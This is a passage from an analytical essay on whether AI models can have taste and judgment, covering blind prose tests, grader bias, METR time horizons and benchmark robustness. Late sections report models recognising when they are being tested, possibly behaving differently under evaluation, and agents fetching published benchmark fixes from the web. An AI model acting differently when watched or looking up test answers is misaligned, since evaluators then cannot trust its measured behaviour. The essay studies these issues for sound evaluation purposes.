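Trained writers clearly preferred human prose to prompted AI prose, while general readers slightly preferred the AI prose (57%). Both groups preferred the AI prose after the models were fine-tuned. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, general readers scored only 0.08 when judging quality, compared with 0.41 for trained writers. The general readers' 57% therefore reflects a slight overall preference rather than a shared standard of quality.

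Fine-tuning seems to have worked by removing the usual chatbot style. Detection software recognised 97% of the prompted AI texts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more easily a prompted text could be detected, the less the trained writers liked it, and features such as the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect. The 2024 models could evidently write prose that experts liked, but prompting alone didn't produce it. The test is a limited measure of taste because the instructions specified the content and the fine-tuned model learned from a particular author's complete works. A good 450-word passage also doesn't show that a model can sustain a novel.

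Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, offer an explanation for such split verdicts. They measured 17 features of 1,471 stories that 101 readers had rated, then estimated how much weight each reader gave each feature. The readers fell into two groups. The first, mostly lay readers, cared about readability and rich language. The second, mostly experts, cared more about how themes develop, variety of rhetoric and changes in emotion. If this is right, collecting more votes from the first group won't show what the second group prefers.

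Popular success is therefore weak evidence of literary quality as the experts judge it. Todd reports that readers of a New York Times quiz in 2026 preferred AI text to passages by novelists such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time, and that books with more than a quarter of their text written by AI now earn about 10% of book revenue. Both facts show that many people like AI prose, or at least don't mind it, but not that the trained writers in the blind test would now change their minds.

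### How votes become a ranking

Public leaderboards for writing and design show people two pieces of work at a time and ask which is better. The usual way to combine the votes is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength *s* and assumes that

probability that A beats B = *s*(A) / [*s*(A) + *s*(B)]

Software then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, A's strength is 60/40, or 1.5, times B's. Leaderboards often convert such ratios to points, and on the common scale A leads by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B also beats C by 60 to 40, A is 2.25 times as strong as C and should win 2.25/3.25, or about 69%, of votes between them, even if nobody has compared the two. The method can therefore rank many systems without comparing every pair. *UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) used a related method and over 4,000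 expert judgments to rank ten AI tools for building websites.

The ranking model puts quality on a single scale, so it hides disagreements between groups. If all 544 readers in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues had each cast the same number of votes on the prompted prose, the AI would have won about 56% of them and led the human writers by about 40 points. Counting only the trained writers' votes would have put the AI about 175 points behind.

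Readers who vote quickly favour qualities they can appreciate at once, such as easy sentences, surface polish and a familiar form. Length can also help if readers take it as a sign of effort or thoroughness, but they don't always reward it. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* (2025), people liked revised documents more when a model had inserted less text and when it had deleted more.

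A ranking also doesn't measure how good the winner's work is. When the models in AUV-Bench designed pages from written requirements, Kimi K3 won 79.5% of its comparisons, but its pages averaged only 3.18 out of 5. Several of its eleven opponents were small models that could barely produce a usable page, which raised the other models' win rates. Kimi K3 won 66% of its comparisons against six other leading models in a version of the test that gave them all a coding harness.

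The 3.18 also needs some caution. GPT-5.4 rated the generated pages, and Deng and colleagues used designers' ratings of existing pages to convert its ratings into estimates of what designers would give. If GPT-5.4 and the designers agree only moderately, this kind of conversion pulls scores towards the designers' average. An excellent page and an ordinary one could then both end up near 3.

### What model graders prefer

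The pairwise votes in AUV-Bench also came from a model. Such graders are cheap and fast, but many of them prefer AI text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* includes a collection that pairs human passages with AI versions, and experts preferred the human ones. GPT-4o agreed with the experts in only 7.5% of these pairs. OpenAI's later reasoning models agreed more often, o1 in 26% of pairs and o3 in 68%, so the bias depends heavily on the model.

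A model's preference for AI text in general is different from a preference for its own text. Measuring the second requires an outside standard. If experts choose a model's text in 30% of pairs and the model chooses it in 55%, the excess is 25 percentage points. The 55% alone wouldn't show bias, because the model's text might be better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) compared each grader's scores for its own output with the scores from other graders. Every model tested favoured its own output, Gemini 2.5 Pro relatively strongly and GPT-4o only a little. Models in the Qwen family also tended to favour one another, so using another model from the same family as the grader doesn't remove the problem. GPT-4o had a small bias towards its own output here but a very large one towards AI prose in the other study, which is a good reason to measure bias separately for each task.

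The bias also appears with fiction. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a model's scores for stories differed significantly from people's on all 11 aspects of creativity, and on some aspects the model gave every AI story the same score. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models did much worse when a human had written the better story. A model trained with such a scorer is rewarded for writing more like an AI.

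Other results are more favourable to model graders. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the median rating of three people, compared with 0.40 between one person and the other two. The comparison slightly favours Gemini, because three people give a steadier standard than two. The criteria also covered whether a story was logical and complete, which is easier to judge than whether it was beautiful. A survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), concludes that model ratings agree well with people's when ranking whole systems, but only weakly to moderately on single stories. Even system rankings can disagree, as in marketing, where *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found rank correlations with human panels of mostly 0.35 or less, and changing the grader often changed the order.

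An agent that decides whether its own page or story is finished has the harder task, because it must judge a single piece of work that it made itself.

### Does revision improve a draft?

The best evidence that AI editing can satisfy professionals comes from a second experiment in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. The team trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on professional edits and had them produce 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts. A small model trained on the same edits then scored the versions. Nine professional writers ranked three versions of each text from 1 (best) to 3. The first draft had an average rank of 2.26, a randomly chosen edit 2.09, and the highest-scoring edit 1.58.

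Most of the gain came from choosing well among the edits. On average, a random edit ranked 0.17 places better than the draft, and the selected edit ranked another 0.51 places better. The team had already discarded versions that scored lower than the draft, so an unfiltered random edit might have been no improvement. Both the editing and the choosing relied on training with expert examples, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model can improve its prose unaided.

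*Writing as a testbed for open ended agents* followed documents through ten rounds of five edits each, with people rating the result after every round. GPT-4o made small changes, and its ratings rose steadily. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its edits most accurately but added the most text and received lower ratings. Human editors more often proposed removing or replacing text, while the models mostly proposed additions. The models were also poor at predicting which of their suggestions people would accept. The experimenters chose varied edits, so the documents may have drifted further than they would in normal use.

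Newer models don't necessarily keep adding to a text when they revise it. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times, with instructions to be clear and concise. At the most predictable setting, the first revision changed about 6% of the text, and all the abstracts stopped changing, after 2.6 rounds on average. Gemini 3.5 Flash checked ten of the abstracts, and each time it chose the final version and gave it full marks for clarity, conciseness and style. No person rated the results, so the study doesn't show whether readers would share GPT-5.5's preference for the versions it stopped changing.

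Model editing also tends to make texts more alike. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) used 86 essays that people had written and revised before ChatGPT existed. The human revisions were small and went in different directions. When models edited the same essays, they all made larger changes and moved the essays in the same direction. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eleven rounds of revision made arguments more appropriate but also more generic, less fluent and less faithful to their original intent. Human editing only partly reverses the similarity. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), AI drafts that people had edited to match their own style still resembled one another more than unassisted writing did.

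Blind votes on single pairs can't detect this uniformity. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but made the whole set more alike. A reader who sees only one story can notice the improvement but not the similarity.

Repeated revision has done little to improve how web pages look. Deng and colleagues gave seven leading models Claude Code, a harness that let them write and repeatedly edit a page. Four models' scores fell slightly and three rose. The largest rise, from 2.78 to 3.06, may partly reflect fewer broken pages, which count as zero. The compressed scores could also have hidden some real improvement. In *VisRefiner* (2026), people compared models' original web pages with their revised versions, and many revisions brought no visible improvement. The models in that test had a screenshot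 to copy, so they didn't need taste to know what to aim for.

Models seem to revise designs better when they correctly identify the flaws. In AUV-Bench, using a correct diagnosis of a damaged page raised the share of successful repairs by 9 to 24 percentage points for the three models tested. Using a wrong diagnosis lowered Kimi K3's share by 17.5 points. An agent that criticises its own design badly may therefore do better to leave it unchanged.

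### A learnable pattern or a point of view?

People who sell expert feedback to AI companies disagree about whether a model can have taste. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI 'good enough' taste*, Edwin Chen, chief executive of Surge, says models with taste are inevitable because qualities that once seemed uniquely human "turn out to be patterns the models can learn". Ben Huffman, who runs the creative hiring platform Contra, says models can improve from people's preferences but will never make something truly tasteful and new, because "they just don't have a pulse".

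Several experiments support Chen. A small model trained on only a thousand edited paragraphs predicted expert verdicts better than much larger models did. Feng and colleagues trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 2,000 expert choices between images, and it performed almost as well as one with 397 billion. Trained writers preferred human prose to the AI's at first, but they preferred the AI's after it was fine-tuned on a single author's works, at a median cost of $81.

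The strongest argument for giving models a point of view is that training on average scores can favour work that is nobody's favourite. Suppose half of a design's viewers like bold work and half like spare work. Each group gives its preferred style 9 out of 10 and the other style 3, and everyone gives a safe compromise 7. The bold and spare designs both average 6, so a model trained on average scores learns to produce the compromise. Marco and colleagues cite a finding that training models on human preferences reduced a measure of their verbal originality by about 30%. *Correct for Whom?*, by Goree, Khoo and Crandall, connects attempts to predict individual taste with an argument from feminist aesthetics that supposedly objective standards tend to be biased. Some studies build averaging into their methods. *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025), for instance, assigns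 each artwork a single hidden level of quality and deliberately limits disagreement between raters.

But developers don't have to train on averages. The fine-tuned ChatGPT learned from one author and lost the generic style that experts disliked, so a model can reproduce a distinctive point of view, not only a popular compromise. This counts against Huffman's claim that the obstacle is the lack of a pulse. It doesn't show that the model had its own point of view, because the researchers chose the author. Nick Heiner of Surge similarly told Fast Company that the result of training depends on the taste of the experts and their managers.

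None of these experiments tests the harder part of Huffman's claim, which is about originality, because they all score models against preferences people already had. A test of originality would have to let a model develop a style without a named author to imitate, then check whether critics who disliked it at first came to value it. Human taste will also keep changing. Ben Blumenrose, a designer and investor, told Fast Company that AI-generated websites are five times better than they were a year ago, and he expects designers to respond with stranger and more personal work. Expert verdicts would then go out of date, and the models trained on them and the benchmarks built from them would regularly need new verdicts.

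## Does progress on checkable tasks carry over to work that needs judgment?

Developers can improve a model's code by running tests, which cost almost nothing and return results in seconds. To improve its prose, they have to pay experts to judge it, and keep paying as tastes change. Models' judgment in other work will improve slowly unless the skill they gain from tests in programming and mathematics carries over, in which case other work will see the same rapid progress as programming.

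### Why training favours quick and reliable scores

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring attempts more likely, so it needs many scores. A doctor who decides against another scan may wait months to learn how the patient fares, and even a good decision can end badly through bad luck. Choosing a new research direction has the same problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives it as an example of work whose success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

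Grading takes even more work when verdicts are unreliable. If three graders each pick the better of two attempts 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). If each grader is right only 60% of the time, a majority vote needs about 65 graders to reach 95%. Anthropic's TASTE data implied a similar individual accuracy, 62%, for researchers who judged proposals alone.

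The evidence so far fits this explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, which AI companies had deliberately targeted. It found no clear speedup on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. But it had only about a year of data on that test from before reasoning models appeared, so it could easily have missed a change.

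### How skill could spread

An agent that has learned to plan, keep track of a long job and look for its own mistakes while programming may do the same when it drafts a contract. Todd argues that AI does generalise in this way from easily checked tasks to others. Scores on LMCA, the benchmark of philosophical arguments, have risen steadily, which is consistent with this claim because no program can check whether an objection is good. But developers may also have trained these models on experts' opinions about reasoning, which could explain some or all of the rise.

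Developers can also score work that is hard to check by collecting expert verdicts or having a model grade the attempts. Todd regards checkability as a matter of degree, so that the usual training methods still work on tasks that are harder to check but take longer. The small model that learned to predict professional editors' preferences from a thousand paragraphs supports this view. But a model trained this way learns whatever the grader rewards, including the grader's mistakes.

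Third, progress on checkable tasks could help indirectly by leading to a learning algorithm that needs fewer examples, which would help most where good verdicts are scarce. Todd thinks that finding such an algorithm is probably a checkable task, because researchers can measure how well the resulting models learn, and that it could happen in as little as a year. This is the most speculative of the three routes, whereas ordinary transfer should already be visible in tests of current models.

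### What a time horizon measures

METR reports ability as a length of time. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. For most tasks, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times per task and fits a curve to the results. With *t* for the length of a task, *h* for the 50% horizon and *k* for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

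success rate = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*]

When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 1/2. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because it demands more reliability.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

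*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR in November, estimates that models' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or increase about tenfold per year. METR's first estimate was a doubling every seven months, or a little more than a threefold increase per year (*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR, 2025). The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks that still have checkable answers.

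The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than their length in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times and for people who had failed. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and change the trend.

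The same proportional increase in task length does not always require the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. This casts some doubt on the earlier part of the time-horizon trend, but less on recent growth, because the relation between human time and difficulty is close to regular for longer tasks.

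METR's older set of tasks had too few long ones to measure the newest models well. Cotra, who works at METR, noted in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that long tasks were more likely than shorter ones to have a guessed human time instead of a measured one. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The November update added tasks that take people far longer, which should help, though timing people on week-long jobs is slow and expensive.

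### METR's tasks without an answer key

All the tasks used to measure the time horizon are self-contained, with instructions that specify what counts as success. METR describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. In earlier studies, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results were substantially worse when people judged the whole product than when it was scored automatically. The second effect also appeared when the maintainers rejected about half of the AI code changes that had passed their tests.

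The November update therefore included some tasks that need more judgment. In one, models had to decide what was worth measuring and design a new evaluation of AI systems. METR's researchers, the kind of people who would use such an evaluation, scored the designs.

According to a Newsroom America summary, METR's staff did not consider any of the models' evaluations useful, but METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, since an evaluation can be competently designed and still not be worth running. The summary doesn't define the bar, so "above the bar" does not necessarily mean that the models meet the standard of a professional evaluator.

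In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) reported in September that it had included LMCA in its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

Kinniment and colleagues report that models are also improving on hard-to-score work, but a move from one grade to another can't be converted into a doubling time. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might be small or large. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

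In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that no public model had solved before. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the same model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was one task, but the agents in the shadow evaluation showed a similar weakness when they ran hundreds of experiments competently and then drew the wrong conclusion about what to pursue.

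### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Companies that use agents every day can measure them on work that somebody needed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. The task lengths are how long the work would take a person.

The average covers large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at monitoring the training of new models but had a 75% failure rate on complex code for inference, which means running a finished model for users. The agents did far worse at code than at noticing when a process had gone wrong, even though code is supposed to be easier for AI because tests can check it. Ease of checking may explain how models gain a skill, but it doesn't reliably predict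 which of two jobs they will do better. Difficulty also matters, and the code that serves models to millions of users is probably very difficult.

In an earlier report of the same name, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI agent classifies the outcome of each task, and the published success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks succeeded, 35 failed and 25 were uncertain, the published rate would be 53% (40 of 75), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 65%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common in work where success is a matter of judgment, so the figures, though drawn from real work, lean towards tasks that are easy to check.

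Unlike METR's tasks, these had no full specifications written in advance. Researchers gave instructions in their own words and often stepped in when an agent went wrong. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The published count doesn't distinguish between interventions that supply a missing password and those that rescue the whole project.

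OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Deciding what to work on made up a minimal fraction of it, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The rise from 23% to 46% is therefore evidence that agents have become better at carrying out tasks someone else chose. It provides almost no evidence of whether they would choose tasks well, because OpenAI's researchers have rarely asked them to.

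### Professional documents and legal work

GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, comes closer to measuring quality as a client would see it. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex each won or tied 70.9% of these comparisons.

Because the score includes ties, 50% is not the level at which the model equals the professionals. If a share *T* of comparisons are ties and the two sides win equally often, each side wins (1 − *T*)/2, so an equally good model would score

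(1 − *T*)/2 + *T* = (1 + *T*)/2

If 20% of comparisons are ties, a model that wins as often as it loses scores 60%, because the score counts both wins and ties. A score of 70.9% puts the model ahead unless ties make up more than 42% of the comparisons, so these models probably did produce the better document more often than the professionals did. But someone had already decided that the client needed this document and what it should contain, and professionals often use their judgment to make those decisions. The score also counts a slightly weaker report and a disastrous one equally as losses, although an employer would care a great deal about the difference.

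Models are less capable at legal work, but they are improving quickly. Harvey, a company that sells AI software to lawyers, created the Harvey LAB benchmark to test agents on realistic legal tasks. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 could not complete any of the tasks in March 2026, and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. He doesn't explain who judges the work or how much the instructions leave open, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better legal judgment and how much from following long instructions more accurately.

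A completion rate can also exaggerate both the early failure and the later progress. If a task has 20 parts and counts as complete only when all of them are right, an agent that gets each part right 80% of the time completes about 1% of tasks (0.8²⁰). At 91% per part, it completes about 15%, so a moderate gain in reliability looks like a sudden new ability. The strict rule may still be the right one for a law firm, because a contract with one bad clause can cost more than it saves.

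Todd's other evidence from business is less systematic. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, which shows that lawyers expect it to be useful. In January, Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, described AI's output as mostly "garbage". Four months later he said agents were doing in hours or days what staff with advanced finance degrees used to do in weeks or months. His account deserves some weight because a hedge fund has good reasons to find out whether an analysis is sound. But he is only one executive, and he gave no figure for how often the agents were wrong.

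### A gap in level or a gap in speed?

Todd's central argument is that people mistake AI being worse at some tasks for AI failing to improve at them. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that the gaps will soon close. Todd allows that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, though probably still fast.

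Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Naam predicts a model's METR horizon from its general benchmark scores, then compares it with the length of task the company's agents complete 80% of the time. The predicted horizon is 33 times the actual length at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. For September's most advanced model, Naam's method predicts 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

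Part of this gap may come from differences in the people the agents are compared with. METR's tasks are new to the people who attempt them, so its times are those of a new employee or a freelancer. An experienced researcher might take half an hour to do what takes a newcomer two and a half hours. If OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the project, the same agent doing the same job would, in this example, seem to have a horizon five times longer on METR's scale, which would still leave a large gap.

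The two writers disagree less than it seems, because a gap in level can be converted into a delay. If real-world horizons grow steadily, the time they need to reach today's benchmark horizons is

delay = log₂(gap) × doubling time

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. At METR's rate of 3.6 months each, that takes 18 months, less than Todd's couple of years. So Naam's figures and Todd's conclusion can both be right, as long as performance on real work grows as fast as performance on benchmarks. The table shows how much the result depends on that condition. The tenfold gap is a rough estimate at 50% success. It compares METR's 27 hours with the about two and a half hours that OpenAI's 46% implies.

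| Gap between benchmark and real work | Delay if real-work horizons double every 3.6 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 33 times | 1.5 years | 2.9 years | 5.0 years |
| 133 times | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 7.1 years |

If real work improves more slowly than benchmarks, the gap also widens over time. With doubling times of 7 months for real work and 3.6 months for benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would grow to about 100-fold within a year.

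OpenAI's own figures allow a rough estimate of the speed of progress. The curve that METR uses implies that the odds of success on a task are (*h*/*t*)^*k*, where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the agent's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On tasks of two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, which raised the odds by a factor of 2.85. If an agent's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, *k* is 0.86, and the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.85^(1/0.86), or about 3.4, which is one doubling every four months. If the 80% horizon is only a tenth of the 50% horizon, the doubling time is 2.8 months.

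Both results are close to METR's 3.6 months, as Todd would expect. They are only estimates, because the tasks in October differed from those in March. Researchers may have learned which jobs to give to agents and how to describe them, which would make progress look faster than it was. They may also have given agents harder jobs as the agents improved, which would make progress look slower.

Naam instead measures speed by the growth in agents' 80% horizon, the length of task they complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October, this horizon grew much more slowly for OpenAI's agents than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But an 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible tasks, such as requests that make no sense or need a file that doesn't exist. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. If 15% of its tasks become impossible,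 its 50% horizon falls by a third, to 6.6 hours, but its 80% horizon falls to 24 minutes. If 20% are impossible, its 80% horizon is zero, however much it improves at the rest.

Critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, who added a reply to the essay. One point in Naam's favour is that many jobs that seem impossible are only badly described. A good employee asks what a vague request means and reports a missing file. An agent that does neither has failed at something that needs judgment, so excluding all such tasks would overstate its ability. Success rates on very short tasks would help settle this. If agents fail about 15% of jobs that take a person one minute, and that rate hardly changes between models, then the obstacle is in the requests or in how agents handle them, and longer benchmark horizons won't remove it.

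Naam is right about agents' level of ability. An agent with a one-day horizon on METR's tasks can't be trusted with a day of ordinary company work, and METR itself warns against interpreting the horizon that way. The evidence favours Todd on the speed of progress for tasks that people define and hand over, at least at the 50% success standard. The evidence for his view is much weaker for work in which the agent has to decide what is worth doing. LMCA scores have risen steadily, and the evaluations that models design for METR have gone from clearly inadequate to borderline. But on TasteVal, the quality of the best models' final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months, while their efficiency has lately doubled every three months.

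Both writers also rely on what people have been able to measure. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program must be able to score them. Todd's examples and OpenAI's success rates also favour such tasks, though to a lesser degree, because each of Todd's examples needed a rating, a vote or a sales figure, and OpenAI's rates exclude uncertain outcomes. None of these trends include decisions that can't be scored for years, such as which research programme to fund.

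## What tests would show that these abilities are robust?

An ability is robust if the quality of the model's choices stays about the same when somebody repeats the run, rewords the request, moves to an unfamiliar field, changes the harness or takes away the feedback. The choices themselves may differ, as when a designer lays out the same page in two ways that are both good. A single excellent app doesn't establish robustness, because the agent may have had a common job, an unusually detailed prompt or a lucky run.

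### Does a test measure the ability it is named after?

Nobody can observe judgment directly, so testers have to infer it from scores. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about an ability. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, about a third had a human baseline, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The papers date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer benchmarks do better, such as TasteVal, which has both human experts and published uncertainty intervals.

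*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two standard criteria for a test's validity. Its scores should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity), and be less closely related to scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). Existing tests of judgment look weak on the first criterion. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index built mainly from rated philosophical arguments, but scored 51% on TASTE, about the same as guessing. The two tests may measure different abilities, or TASTE's 92 pairs may be too few to rank models.

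A model's score can also depend on skills the test isn't meant to measure. Bean and colleagues recommend checking for this, especially when a benchmark requires answers in a particular format. The reasoning model whose accuracy in the Game of 24 fell to exactly zero after it criticised its answers probably got the format wrong, not the arithmetic.

Wrong answer keys cause a similar problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. If a task's key is wrong, an agent that solves the task and reports high confidence looks overconfident.

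### Answers seen before and questions reworded

A model's training data may have included the test material. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (AI Evaluation Digest, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped relying on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because many of its problems were flawed and models had increasingly been exposed to them in training. An agent can also look the answer up. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), DeepSeek and Qwen agents with web access fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts on the same benchmark. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access.

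The experiment that switched agents' own tests on and off also used SWE-bench Verified. If a model has memorized a fix, testing it adds little, so the results could understate how useful self-testing is on new work.

Scores can also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Earlier sections described models that changed their favourite image when the order changed, and a grader whose accuracy halved with a different prompt. Code agents have the same weakness. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) rewrote programs in ways developers often do, without changing their behaviour, and agents' average success fell from 32.8% to 19.1%. Some of the rewritten programs may be harder for people too, so only a human baseline on the same code would show how much of the drop is specific to models.

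Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on five rewordings of each task. Performance fell much more for some models than for others. Most models handled technical failures well, such as a tool that stopped responding, so they were more sensitive to harmless rewording than to real faults.

### Changing the harness

A model's score also depends on the software around it, called the harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. But scores also vary between runs in the same harness, and most comparisons don't measure that variation.

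Liu and Han measured the effect of changing the harness by running seven models in three harnesses and repeating many of the runs with nothing changed. In the typical comparison on 45 hard tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a simple rerun. No harness was best overall, but the choice mattered for particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, but led one of them by 14 points with a DeepSeek model. OpenCode probably did worse with the Qwen model because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a length limit cut off its response. This would lower a score for judgment even though it has nothing to do with judgment.

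Other comparisons found that the choice of harness had small effects on success. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither product beat METR's own harnesses with the two models tested. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points among three harnesses on 50 tasks, though one harness used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. With so few tasks, all but the largest difference could easily be due to chance.

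A tester who compares harnesses therefore needs to include reruns as a control and test more than one model. Robustness to rewritten code also depends on the combination of model and harness. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that a model that is robust in one harness can be the most fragile in another.

### Models that recognise a test

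An agent that knows it is being tested might work more carefully than usual, or report its failures more honestly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

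When asked about the motive behind conversations from GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% as tests, but it classed over 89% as tests when asked where the same conversations came from. Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on their behaviour. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

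Awareness of being tested probably distorts tests of honesty more than tests of skill, since an agent that can build a good app usually has no reason to build a bad one. Tests of honesty also seem easier for models to spot. METR's *Notes* summarise a November 2026 study by Girit, Hariharan and Shor, in which recent models increasingly distinguished alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. An obstacle planted to test an agent's honesty should therefore be ordinary, such as an expired password.

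### What 90% reliability means

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds five times in a row is

0.9⁵ = 0.59

or 59%. To succeed five times in a row 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of 97.9% per run. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with unpredictable failures on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

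An average of 90% can also come from an agent that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Its chance of five successes on a randomly chosen task is then 90%, not 59%. This agent is much easier to work with, since its owner can learn which jobs to keep away from it. To tell the two agents apart, a tester has to repeat each task. Rabanser and colleagues use the measure

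consistency = average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

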